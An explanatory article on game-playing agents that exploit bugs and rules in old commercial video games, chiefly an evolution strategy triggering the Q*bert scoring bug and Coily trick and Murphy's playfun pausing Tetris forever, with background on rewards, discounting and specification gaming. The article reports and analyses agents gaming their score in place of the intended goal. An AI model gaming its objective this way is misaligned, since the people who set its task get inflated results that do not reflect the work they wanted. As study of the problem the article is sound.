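# Agents that exploit bugs and rules in commercial video games

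## How a program plays a commercial video game

Since the early 2010s, researchers have had computer programs play commercial video games, mostly old ones, and judged the programs by their scores. Some of these programs did well, or put off losing, in ways their makers had not foreseen. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes a program that finished the first level of Q*bert and then jumped about, seemingly at random, until the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program for Nintendo games that paused Tetris just before the next piece would have ended the game and never resumed. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that programs playing Road Runner learn to die at a precise moment on the first level, which makes them repeat part of it and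 earns more points than the second level would.

The setup is much the same in all of these cases. It consists of a game, a computer that can run it, and an agent, which is a program that chooses the button presses. The agent either learned how to choose them beforehand or searches for good ones during play.

### One cycle of play

A game cartridge holds the game's code in a chip of read-only memory, or ROM, and people now use "ROM" for the code itself. A cartridge for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, typically holds only two to four kilobytes, and the console has 128 bytes of working memory for tracking everything that changes during play.

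An emulator is software that imitates a console so that a modern computer can run the original ROM. In Murphy's description of emulating the Nintendo Entertainment System, the emulator uses an array of 2,048 bytes as the console's memory, carries out the ROM's instructions one after another as the console's processor would, and connects the input to eight bits that represent the controller's eight buttons. Because the game runs from the same code that was sold in shops, it keeps the original bugs, though the emulator can also have flaws of its own. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote Atari games for research in *TOYBOX* and found it nearly impossible to match the originals bug for bug. A port, which is a version of a game rewritten for another machine, can also differ from the original, so the Atari 2600 version of an arcade game may have bugs that the arcade machine lacks.

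Unlike a home console, an emulator can also replay a game exactly, since the same button presses from the same starting point produce the same result every time. It can run the game much faster than the console would, and it can store a save state, a complete snapshot of the console, and resume play from it any number of times.

The emulator does not measure how well a player is doing. Researchers add a layer of software that does, and this layer and the emulated game together form the environment. The best-known example is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an Atari emulator named Stella. For each game, someone has to work out where the console's memory stores the score and how to tell that the game is over. The environment can then report a reward, the number that the agent's training or search tries to increase. In Atari research this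 is usually the change in the score since the last report.

In Road Runner, each turn of the loop starts with the emulator producing a picture of 160 by 210 pixels. The researchers' code usually simplifies the picture before the agent receives it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four so that the agent could tell which way things were moving. The agent then chooses one of 18 actions, which combine the joystick's nine positions with the button up or down. The emulator holds that action for four frames, a fifteenth of a second of play, while the game's code moves the bird, perhaps over some birdseed. If the score rises by 100, the reward is 100, and the loop repeats with the next picture.

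An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. It is usually a neural network, and the one in *Back to Basics* had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers using the rewards that the agent collects as it plays. An evolution strategy, the method that found the Q*bert bug, instead makes many randomly altered copies of the policy, has each one play, and moves the policy towards the copies that scored best. With either method, the agent receives pictures and rewards, but no manual or explanation of the game.

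Other agents hardly learn at all. They use save states to try out sequences of button presses, returning to the saved point after each one, and then commit to the most promising. With 18 actions available at each of 60 frames, there are about 10^75 ways to play a single second. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that an exhaustive search, deciding every five frames with 100,000 simulated steps per frame, could look only about a third of a second ahead. Practical methods therefore sample a small part of the possibilities.

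Murphy's Nintendo program is a searcher of this kind, with two unusual features that matter for the Tetris case. First, it reads the console's memory instead of the screen. Second, it uses a short recording of a person playing to find which bytes of memory tend to go up, and it treats further increases in those bytes, rather than in the game's score, as progress. The bytes may include the score, but they may also include a counter that only tracks time.

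### Episodes, lives and later points

An episode is one play of the game, from the start to game over or a time limit. Bellemare and colleagues point out that an agent could make a game of Tennis last forever by refusing to serve, so their environment can end an episode after a set number of frames. In their experiments, the limit was 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. A paused game would also last until the limit.

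Many games give the player several lives, and researchers have disagreed about whether a lost life should end the episode. DeepMind ended training episodes at each lost life for Deep Q-Networks, the program that in 2015 first reached human-level play in a large share of Atari games, so that the agent would learn to avoid dying. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly because ending them at each lost life can hurt performance and partly because it gives the agent extra information about the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes run through all the lives, up to 25,000 steps, so that the agent could learn strategies that span several lives.

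Whether training continues after a death determines whether an agent can learn to gain points by dying. If training stops at every death, the agent never collects the points that come afterward.

There is also the question of how much a later point should count. Most learning agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

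R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can take one of two three-step routes. The safe route yields 10 points at every step. The slow route yields 32 points at the last step and nothing before it.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Game score | Discounted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 + 0 + 25.9 = 25.9 |

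The slow route gives the better score, but the discounted agent takes the safe one. Values of γ closer to 1 weaken this effect but don't remove it. At 0.99, with fifteen decisions a second, a point ten seconds away counts for only about a fifth of a point now. Researchers nevertheless evaluate the trained agent on the undiscounted score. Machado and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and note that agents generally do better when they train on the discounted sum. The evolution strategy in *Back to Basics* has no discount factor because it compares versions of the policy by their score over a whole episode.

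Many researchers also clip the reward. Because scores differ greatly in size between games, the Deep Q-Networks team recorded each change in score only as plus one, zero or minus one. An agent trained on clipped rewards cannot distinguish a 10-point event from a 1,000-point event. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and observed that their agents paid more attention to whatever brought large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Alien, for instance, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for each new arrival. It could not tell when the invincibility ran out.

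### Intentions, code, score and purpose

To understand surprising play like this, it helps to distinguish what the game's designers intended, what the code does, what the score counts, and what the researchers wanted to learn. These four mostly coincide when a person plays in the ordinary way, which is presumably why they are easy to confuse.

In *Road Runner*, the score can diverge from the intended goal even though the code works. The Farama Foundation's page on the game describes the goal as outrunning the coyote while avoiding the hazards of the desert, but points come from eating seeds and steel shot and from destroying the coyote. The designers could expect a human player to see these points as rewards along the way. An agent is rewarded only for points, so if it can collect them without outrunning the coyote, the reward does not penalise it for doing so. Machado and colleagues warn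 more generally that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

The score can also fail to measure what researchers care about. Bellemare and colleagues used it to measure general competence, the ability to cope with many different tasks without special preparation for each. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, however, the best score among their learning agents and simple comparison programs came from doing nothing, which is no evidence of competence. A program that never really plays gets this score because it never loses a point.

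Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues argue in *Specification gaming* (2020) that when researchers use Atari games only to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, it does not matter whether the agent succeeds through a loophole, and finding one may even be a good sign. It does matter when someone wants the intended outcome itself, such as a robot arm stacking one block on another. On this view, the Q*bert agent did what a researcher in optimisation had asked of it, even though it departed from what the game's designers intended.

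### Bug, exploit and specification gaming

A bug is behaviour of the game's code that its programmers did not intend. An exploit is a way of gaining an advantage from a bug, or from a rule used in a way its designers did not foresee. The term implies neither praise nor blame for whoever uses the exploit.

In a hypothetical diving game, the player must reach a sunken ship and earns 100 points for each pearl collected on the way. The designer has made the pearls in one cave reappear whenever the diver enters, so that a player who returns after losing a life does not find the cave empty. An agent discovers that it can swim in and out of the cave and collect the same pearls forever. The code works as the designer intended, but the designer did not foresee this use of the rule.

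Suppose the game also gives a bonus at the surface for each pearl in the diver's bag, and stores the number of pearls in a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. A crab steals one pearl whenever it touches the diver. If the bag is empty, the code subtracts one from zero, the byte wraps round to 255, and the diver receives a bonus for 255 pearls on surfacing. This is a bug, because the designer meant the crab to penalize the player.

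Both are exploits, and more specifically score exploits, meaning play that raises the score without pursuing the game's stated objective, which here is the ship. Someone who saw only the final scores could not tell them apart.

Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its author wanted. Here, the author is the person who set the agent its task, not the person who designed the game. The pearl loop and the crab trick are both specification gaming if a researcher rewarded points in the hope that the diver would learn to reach the ship, but the same play is not specification gaming if the researcher wanted to know how high a score the algorithm could find.

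### Why old console games became the standard test

Researchers relied on old consoles mainly in the 2010s. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tests that were varied, interesting enough to resemble problems people might actually face, and made by someone else, so that researchers could not shape the tasks, knowingly or not, to suit their own methods. The Atari 2600 had more than 500 original games, from shooters to puzzles. Its hardware was simple enough for an ordinary computer to emulate at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, and a program could play every game through the same interface. In 2018 Foley and colleagues called Atari games the de facto benchmark for reinforcement learning in both universities and industry.

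Murphy made use of the small memory of Nintendo's console. Programmers had to use that memory sparingly, so they usually stored values such as the number of lives or the current level at fixed addresses, where another program can find them.

The designers of commercial video games wrote their scoring rules to entertain people, and had no reason to ask what would happen if a player pursued only the score. Researchers who adopted the games as tests kept those rules, and the bugs, unchanged. Those who valued the games because they were designed independently of the research did not dwell on this side effect.

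Agents have since played far larger games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents an agent that finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours of real-time play. The agent reads the pixels on the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its recurring failures now have less to do with controlling the game than with memory and learning from what happens during play.

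## A programming error: the Q*bert scoring bug

Q*bert began as an arcade game, and Parker Brothers published a port for the Atari 2600 in 1983. The player hops a small round creature around a pyramid of 21 cubes in six rows. Each cube changes colour when the creature lands on it. Once every cube has the target colour, the round ends, the player collects a bonus and a new pyramid appears. Hopping off the edge loses a life, as does running into most of the other creatures. The player starts with four lives, according to Arcade History's page on the cartridge.

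The most persistent enemy is Coily, a purple snake that looks like a spring and chases the player. Discs float beside the pyramid, and a player with Coily close behind can jump onto one and ride it back to the top, while Coily leaps after him and falls. Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1988) gives these values:

| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Changing a cube to the target colour | 25 |
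| Catching the green ball | 100 |
| Catching Sam, another creature | 300 |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | 500 |
| Completing a round | 3,100 |

The first round is worth 3,625 points, 525 for colouring the cubes and 3,100 for finishing. Luring Coily over the edge once earns as many points as colouring 20 cubes. The player gets an extra life after the first five rounds and another every four rounds after that, regardless of score.

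### The evolution strategy, line by line

In 2017, a team at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter came across the bug while testing whether this success depended on the team's specialised algorithm. They compared that algorithm with a much simpler one from the 1970s on eight games.

The simple algorithm is a short loop. Write θ (theta) for the policy network's 1.7 million adjustable numbers.

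1. Start with random values for θ.
2. Draw 1.7 million random numbers, ε (epsilon), from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiply them by a step size σ (sigma) and add them to θ. The result is a slightly altered policy, an "offspring".
3. Have the offspring play one episode and record its total score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 798 offspring, each with its own ε and its own score.
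5. Sort the offspring by score and keep the best 50.
6. Move θ towards those 50, with more weight on the better ones, and return to step 2.

The move in step 6 is

θ_new = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where ε₁ belongs to the best offspring, ε₂ to the second best, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and fall with the logarithm of the rank i:

wᵢ = (log 50.5 − log i) / Σⱼ (log 50.5 − log j), with j running from 1 to 50

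This gives the best offspring about 8.2% of the weight, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%.

These weights depend only on rank. Suppose there are four offspring, scoring 300, 1,200, 4,100 and 950,000 points, and the algorithm keeps the best two. The same formula, with 2.5 in place of 50.5, gives the winner 80% of the weight and the runner-up 20%. If the winner had scored 4,200 instead of 950,000, θ would have moved to the same place. A freak score guarantees first place in that round of the loop, but it has no more effect on θ than a narrow win would.

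Each round had 798 offspring because one of the 400 processors tested the current policy while the other 399 ran two offspring each. Each training run took ten hours, which the researchers label "5 hours" because it equals five hours on 800 processors. They also included a standard rule for adjusting σ during training, but σ stayed almost constant because there were so many parameters and at most a few thousand rounds.

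The algorithms performed about equally well in the experiment. The simple strategy did significantly better than the researchers' own version of OpenAI's algorithm in 9 of 24 pairings and significantly worse in 7. The researchers noticed the strange Q*bert play when they watched the trained agents.

### The blinking pyramid

After one agent cleared the first pyramid, it kept hopping. The second round did not begin, the platforms blinked, no enemies threatened the agent, and its score rose rapidly. Players of the old console discussed a video the researchers had posted in *ai beats qbert in all new way*, a thread that LS650 started on the AtariAge forum in 2018. The user Atariboy wrote there that the agent had first lost three lives in quick succession by jumping off the bottom row, then finished the pyramid on its last life.

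Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the simple strategy on the game three times and had each final policy play 30 test games. The scores after five hours of training were:

| Training run | Mean score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 |

In the best run, the standard deviation is much larger than the mean, as it would be if a few scores were enormous and many were small. In the February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that 22 of the 30 test games ended with a low score, and that the bug yielded close to 1 million points within the time limit. According to the instructions in *meta_pop*, a copy of the code that liorfuks posted on GitHub, the bug likewise appeared in 8 out of 30 games, and anyone who wants to see it should rerun the program until it appears.

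These figures fit together. The preprint does not give the average of the 22 low games, but suppose it was 10,000:

- All 30 games: 30 × 263,242 = 7,897,260 points
- The 22 low games: 22 × 10,000 = 220,000 points
- Each of the other eight: (7,897,260 − 220,000) / 8 ≈ 960,000 points

Assuming 5,000 points per low game instead of 10,000 would raise the average of the other eight only slightly, from about 960,000 to about 973,000. The estimate also fits the spread of scores, since 22 scores of 10,000 and eight of 960,000 have a standard deviation of about 427,000, close to the 433,050 in the table. The mean of 263,242 is therefore not a typical score. This agent usually scored about as poorly as the others, but in a little more than a quarter of its games it scored nearly a million.

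The network was the same in all 30 games, and it always chose the action with the highest output. The games differed at the start, where the researchers inserted up to 30 idle actions at random. This made no difference in other Q*bert runs. The three agents that they trained for five hours with OpenAI's algorithm scored 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 points, each getting the same score in all 30 of its games. For the agent that found the bug, a slightly different start could lower the score by 950,000 points. It had learned a sequence of moves that sometimes set off the bug, but apparently not how to recover the sequence when the timing was off.

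The score also exceeded what the game could display. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that the counter returns to zero after 99,999 and that it did so many times in a single game. The paper puts the previous record at around 24,000 points.

If the score rolls over from 99,999 to zero and the environment counts the drop as a negative reward, the agent loses everything it has earned, and its total can never pass 99,999. Since the recorded totals came close to a million, the environment must have avoided this, perhaps by reading a digit that the screen does not show.

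Other games had the same problem at a higher threshold. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an agent whose scores in Asterix climbed to a million and then collapsed to random values, because the environment issued a reward of minus one million at that point. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but a weaker agent could have had a higher reported score. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes the same fault in Montezuma's Revenge and a patch to the environment that let the algorithm learn to score more than a million.

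### Luring Coily over the edge

The evolution strategy also produced an agent that gathered some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the first round. Instead, it waited until Coily was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily jumped after it and died, the agent collected the points, and the cycle repeated.

Why did the agent not run out of lives? The published explanations conflict, even among those by the same researchers.

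| Account | What happens to the life |
| --- | --- |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues, preprint, February 2018 | The agent loses it, but killing Coily brings in enough points for an extra life |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues, conference paper, July 2018 | The game does not count it as lost, for an unknown reason |
| Lehman and colleagues | The same as in the conference paper |

The agreement between the last two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chrabaszcz and Hutter are also among the many co-authors of the anecdote collection, but it does show that the researchers changed their minds. By then, news outlets had already repeated the first explanation in their stories about the preprint, including BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* and Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug*, for the technology site TechSpot.

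The manual is strong evidence against the first explanation. According to it, players earn extra lives by completing rounds, the first after round five, and this agent never completed round one. The preprint's account would also require the game to award lives at the extraordinary rate of one per 500 points, since in each cycle the agent loses a life and earns 500 points for the kill.

Players had described the corrected version from their own experience. The Atari Compendium, a reference site for collectors, lists a bug in which a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, does not lose a life. According to the entry, which credits Tom E. Swingle, a player can use the trick to roll over the score counter without leaving the first pyramid. That would take 200 Coilys at 500 points each. In *qbert infinite points*, a thread that mckafka99 started on the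 AtariAge forum in March 2018, the user FujiSkunk describes the same trick and says it works every time.

The conference paper is therefore almost certainly right, and the preprint wrong. The conference paper calls the trick a known bug, but the Compendium lists the agent's version separately because the agent jumped off to the left, from the left-hand cube in the second row. The agent seems to have found a variant of a trick that players already knew.

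### Why the search favoured this play

The training loop selects offspring by total score, regardless of which button presses earned the points or whether the play makes sense as Q*bert. An offspring that stumbles on either behaviour is therefore selected if it outscores its rivals. The blinking pyramid could spread quickly this way, because if about one offspring in sixteen triggers it, those offspring fill all 50 places and θ moves towards them alone. The final policy triggered it in more than a quarter of its test games.

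Three features of the set-up are thought to have helped: scores for whole episodes, episodes that span several lives, and unclipped rewards. They did not all matter equally for both behaviours.

The blinking pyramid was worth far more under the evolution strategy's scoring, which added up all the points in an episode without discounting, than it would be to a learner that discounts later points. A total of 960,000 points is more than 250 times the 3,625 points for clearing the first pyramid in the ordinary way. Spread evenly over the limit of 25,000 decisions, about 28 minutes of play at normal speed, it comes to roughly 38 points per decision. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, even an endless stream of 38 points per decision is worth only 38 / (1 − 0.99) = 3,800 points at the moment it begins, hardly more than clearing the first pyramid.

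The agent needed several lives for the blinking pyramid as well, at least in the game shown in the video. It lost three lives before it finished the round, so the rule that ends a training episode at the first lost life would have stopped this game before the bug could appear.

Ending episodes at each lost life would have prevented the Coily trick if the agent lost a life and earned it back. If the game never deducts the life, the trick would presumably still work under this stricter rule, because the life counter would not drop. Spare lives may still have helped during the search, because jumping when Coily is a little too far away does lose a life, and an offspring with four lives can survive a few bad jumps.

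In Montezuma's Revenge, one version of the agent in *First return, then explore* learned to sacrifice lives, which carried no penalty, to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance sooner. The environment also had a bug that kept an agent on its last life from reaching the next level. The researchers ended that version's episodes at the first death, and this stricter rule avoided the bug without making the game easier.

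Unclipped rewards probably mattered more for the Coily trick than for the blinking pyramid. With clipping, killing Coily earns plus one, the same as colouring a single cube. Colouring a cube takes one hop, while the trick requires waiting for Coily to come close, so the agent would have had little reason to prefer it. Clipping would also have reduced the reward from the blinking pyramid, but the bug would still have been attractive, since a steady stream of points clipped to plus one per decision adds up to as much as 25,000 over an episode, far more than an ordinary game could bring with clipped rewards.

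### On a real console and in the ROM

Some players suspected that the bug was in the emulator. A user named Atariboy thought this was the more likely explanation, having seen odd things on a modern machine that plays old Atari games. Another user tried to keep moving after a round ended and could not.

The doubt lasted about a month. On March 28, 2018, the user gsampson35 announced in mckafka99's thread that he had found the bug, and he later pointed to a video of himself triggering it on his own console. He followed the agent's pattern through the first round, paused for a split second when the round ended, and then moved. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite a reproduction on the original console in their July paper. The bug is therefore in the game as Parker Brothers sold it.

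According to the Atari Compendium, repeating the agent's exact moves, including the slight pause before the first jump, brings out a red Coily on a console or in a current emulator. The blinking round then ends and the next one starts normally. This outcome depends on the pause. During the blinking round, the player can climb only by jumping while the cube beneath Q*bert is blue, and can return to the normal game by jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left. If Q*bert reaches the top, a black Coily appears among garbled graphics and the round resets.

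Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why any of this happens. The most detailed explanation comes from the user ChildOfCv, who revived LS650's thread in July 2020 after studying how the port uses its memory. His theory has four steps:

1. The game keeps a row of bytes with the horizontal positions of objects on the pyramid, one byte for each level below the top. The very next byte in memory is the timer that counts down the bonus at the end of a round.
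2. Coily occasionally moves two squares at once, because of a separate bug.
3. When the agent finished the round, it was in the bottom row with Coily just above it. A double move would have carried Coily past the sixth row into a seventh, which does not exist.
4. The code would then write Coily's horizontal position into the place where a seventh row's byte would be, and that place is the bonus timer. Because the code keeps overwriting the timer, it never reaches zero, and the round never ends.

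Programmers call this mistake writing past the end of an array, and it is common in software of every period. The theory would explain the points as the end-of-round bonus, paid out endlessly, and the lack of enemies on the pyramid as the result of Coily being stuck in an off-screen row. It also fits a post from March 2018, more than two years earlier, in which FujiSkunk wrote that the bug had to do with moving the joystick during the bonus countdown, and that Coily was always on the board when it happened to him.

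ChildOfCv called this explanation a theory. He had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that would let him inspect the memory, and he asked whether anyone had a saved state from a game in progress. Someone with a saved state could easily test the theory by checking whether the timer's byte follows Coily's position during a blinking round. The explanation is specific and plausible but remains unconfirmed.

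### Who knew about the bug

Lehman and colleagues write that even the original developers of Q*bert were unaware of the blinking pyramid after decades of play, but add in passing that these developers had worked on a different version, which makes this much less surprising. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but that he did not expect the arcade version to show it and was not familiar with the ported code. Knight also reports that Davis, as the designer and programmer of the arcade original, felt unable to say much about any port.

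Davis's remark is good evidence that the blinking is not part of the arcade design, but he had no particular reason to know about an error in a port that other people wrote for a different machine. His remark doesn't show what the port's programmer knew, and neither the BBC nor Lehman and colleagues quote anyone who worked on the port.

The agent played the Atari 2600 game in an emulator, but the BBC reported that it had played an updated version, and Knight described the game as a port for the PC. According to one user in mckafka99's thread, the only unusual thing about the software was that the emulator, Stella, was an old release.

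The BBC reported that no human player was believed to have uncovered the agent's tricks. This is wrong for the Coily trick, or at best true only of the leftward variant, and it is doubtful for the blinking pyramid. FujiSkunk recalled encountering the blinking pyramid often enough in earlier years to be sure that it was a bug and not a hardware fault, though he could never produce it reliably and always died before he could take advantage of it. He did not think he had even noticed the extra points. Another user remembered seeing the blinking mode once on a real console. A third, who had played the port heavily when it was new, had never come across it.

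Recollections that surface after a news story deserve some suspicion, but FujiSkunk's is more credible than most because he posted the details about the joystick and the bonus countdown weeks before gsampson35 worked out how to trigger the bug by hand. A few players had probably run into the blinking pyramid before the agent did. I would still credit the agent with some discovery, because there is no sign that anyone had used the bug to score points before 2018.

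### Later agents

Published scores alone are not enough to tell whether a later agent found the same bug; someone has to watch the games. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) lists a Q*bert score of 380,152 for Ape-X DQN, a reinforcement learning agent, over 200 test games. The same table lists 18,398 for an earlier agent, Rainbow, and 12,085 for the average human player. At the first round's rate of 3,625 points, Ape-X DQN would have needed more than a hundred rounds to reach its score without exploits. It may have played that well, or it may have used the blinking pyramid or the Coily trick in some games.

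Agents still find unknown bugs in games this old. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports one in Montezuma's Revenge, found while testing a method for exploring difficult games. If the player carries a key and jumps from a rope onto a platform in a certain room, the game takes the key and awards points as though the player had used it. Another key appears in the first room after a while, so the agent can repeat the process forever. This loop kept the agent in the same level when it was meant to explore. The paper describes a check for the exploit that starts by comparing part of the screen with stored pictures of the room.

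## A permitted control: pausing Tetris before the game is lost

The blinking pyramid in Q*bert came from a mistake in the game's code, but Murphy's program paused Tetris by pressing the start button on Nintendo's controller, which normally pauses the game.

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a well ten columns wide and twenty rows high. The player rotates each piece and moves it sideways as it falls. A completed row disappears and everything above it drops down. The game ends when the stack reaches the top.

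Murphy presented his work on April 1, 2013, at SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous computer science papers. The paper is full of jokes, but Murphy writes in it that the work is "100% real", and he released the code. The code includes two programs, learnfun and playfun. In the abstract of a talk, Murphy explains that learnfun watches a person play and deduces what "winning" is, while playfun searches for the button presses that "win" the most.

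### Learnfun: finding the bytes that rise

Murphy's recording of Super Mario Bros. has about 4,000 frames, a little over a minute of play. Learnfun replays it and checks the console's memory at each frame, on the assumption that winning always makes some value go up.

A single byte often can't represent progress, because it can't hold a number above 255. Learnfun therefore uses lexicographic orderings, which compare lists of bytes the way a dictionary compares words. The list with the larger first byte is greater, and the second byte matters only when the first bytes are equal. In Super Mario Bros., for example, world 2, level 1 comes after world 1, level 4, even though the level number is lower.

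Suppose a recording of a puzzle game has three bytes of interest, A, B and C, at each of five moments. A and B together store the score as 256 × A + B, and C is a timer.

| Moment | A | B | C | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 240 | 10 | 240 |
| 2 | 0 | 240 | 20 | 240 |
| 3 | 0 | 250 | 30 | 250 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 260 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 50 | 260 |

Learnfun builds an ordering one byte at a time, choosing at random among the bytes that qualify. A byte qualifies if, between consecutive moments that the ordering so far leaves tied, it rises at least once and never falls. B can't come first, because it falls from 250 to 4. If A comes first, B can come second, because A rises at the one point where B falls. The ordering is finished when no other byte qualifies.

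This recording can produce three finished orderings: ⟨C⟩, ⟨A, C⟩ and ⟨A, B, C⟩. All of them contain the timer, C, because it keeps rising whenever the score doesn't change. If someone pauses this game and the timer keeps running, all three orderings will register progress.

A one-byte timer returns to zero after 255, but learnfun can place a byte that changes more slowly in front of it, as it does with the score. Learnfun derives 50 orderings from the whole recording, three from each tenth of the recording, and more from frames spaced evenly throughout.

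Learnfun also gives each ordering a weight. It sorts the distinct values that the ordering took during the recording and numbers them from zero. The weight is the position of the value at the end of the recording minus the position of the value at the start, divided by the number of distinct values. The timer in the example gets (4 − 0) / 5 = 0.8. Over thousands of frames, a steady timer would approach the maximum of 1. Murphy's ideal is an ordering that starts at its lowest value, rises steadily and ends at its highest, and a clock fits this perfectly regardless of how well anyone plays.

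Learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into chunks of ten frames, which Murphy calls motifs, and counts how often each occurs. Playfun builds its play from these motifs, so it mostly presses buttons that the person pressed.

### Playfun: trying out futures

Playfun keeps 40 possible futures. Each is a sequence of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames, or roughly one to thirteen seconds. The program repeats this loop:

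1. Save the state of the console.
2. Take the first ten frames of each future as candidates for the next move.
3. Play one candidate, then play each of the 40 futures from the point it leads to. Compare the memory at the end of each future with the memory at the start. Restore the saved state and repeat this for every other candidate.
4. Commit to the candidate with the best score.
5. Drop the five worst futures, replace seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best, and extend any that have become too short with random motifs.

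Choosing ten frames can therefore take 1,600 trial runs. Murphy's high-end desktop computer took an hour to produce about 1,000 frames, or 16 seconds of play.

The score in step 4 is optimistic because it counts the futures in which the learned orderings rise and never goes below zero. A disastrous future neither raises nor lowers a candidate's score. The bad outcome does count against the future itself, which the program may then discard.

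The program needs long futures because a player's fate is often settled before it shows in memory. Once Mario gets too close to an enemy, his death several frames later may already be certain, but the memory changes little until the game returns him to a checkpoint. Murphy found that the program could not avoid deaths properly unless its longest futures extended past that point.

A search like this can also find bugs. In one scene of Super Mario Bros., Mario bounces off a Goomba, a small walking enemy, and rises towards the feet of another. Touching an enemy from below normally hurts him, but the game counts any contact as a stomp if he is moving downward, even when the enemy is above him. His jump peaks just before the second Goomba hits him, so he bounces again and reaches a platform he could not otherwise have reached. Playfun had no representation of stomping or of bugs, and chose these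 button presses only because they led to a future in which the bytes it was trying to increase went up.

### The Tetris game

Nintendo's Tetris opens with several menus, which took up the first fifth of Murphy's recording, so the start button was among the motifs. Playfun spent its first few seconds going into the menu and back out to the title screen.

Murphy judged that, once the game began, the program stacked the pieces worse than random placement would. He suggests the reason was that placing a piece earns a few points, which would have looked like progress and encouraged the program to put pieces down as soon as possible. Clearing a line also earns points, but only after several pieces have landed in the right places, which presumably seldom happens in futures made of random motifs.

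The program played slightly more sensibly as the well filled up, probably because some of the futures now reached the end of the game. It still cleared no lines. It paused just before the next piece would have ended the game and left the game paused.

After pausing the game, Playfun chose a new move for every ten frames, six times per second of game time, and each time it chose one that kept the game paused. Some of the candidates probably contained another press of start, which would have resumed the game. Playfun has no stopping point of its own, so "indefinitely" here means until Murphy ended the run.

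Murphy's only explanation of the Tetris pause is a joke that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from the film *WarGames*, but he does explain a similar pause in another game.

### The pause that ended

In Bubble Bobble, a small dinosaur named Bub traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Starting the game takes two presses of the start button, and the motifs included the second press. On Bub's last life, with monsters close by, playfun paused for about 1,000 frames. It then resumed and quickly killed three monsters.

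According to Murphy, the program probably scored the paused states as modest progress because some bytes kept rising, such as the music cursor, which tracks the position in the background tune. Meanwhile, the loop replaced twelve futures per round, so over a thousand frames, or 100 rounds, the program would have tried about 1,200 new or altered futures while the monsters stood still. Eventually one of them scored better than staying paused.

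Applying this explanation to Tetris is an inference, though a reasonable one. Murphy's plot of the orderings learned for Tetris appears to include frame counters, which rise smoothly from the start of the recording to the end. The scoring rule also suggests that some value in memory kept rising during the pause. If the pause had frozen every byte, staying paused would have scored zero, and because scores never go below zero, it could at best have tied with losing. There is no direct evidence that the Tetris counters run during a pause, but anyone with the ROM and an emulator could check by pausing the game and watching those bytes.

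Pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble because it gave the program more time to search, and there was a good move to find. In Tetris, the next piece was going to end the game, so presumably no sequence of button presses could have helped, however long the program searched.

### Losing had no price of its own

Retellings usually give the program a motive. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely shared list of such cases, says it paused Tetris "to avoid losing". The games site Kotaku says Murphy used high scores to teach the program, which paused "to prevent itself from ever losing".

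Both describe the effect correctly, since the game was not lost. But the program was not designed to avoid losing. Its objective was a weighted collection of bytes whose values had risen in a recording. Some of these bytes probably belonged to the score, but none represented defeat. Losing could matter only through its effect on those bytes, for instance if a counter stopped or the score went back to zero.

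The program's behaviour in other games supports the view that it was not built to avoid losing. After it first finished the second level of Super Mario Bros. cleanly, Mario promptly jumped into the first pit of the third. Murphy says this happened because the objective did not include lives and going back one screen was only a small loss. In Bubble Bobble, Bub wasted his early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to get to the corner where he reappears. *Specification Gaming Examples* also lists those deaths, in a separate entry.

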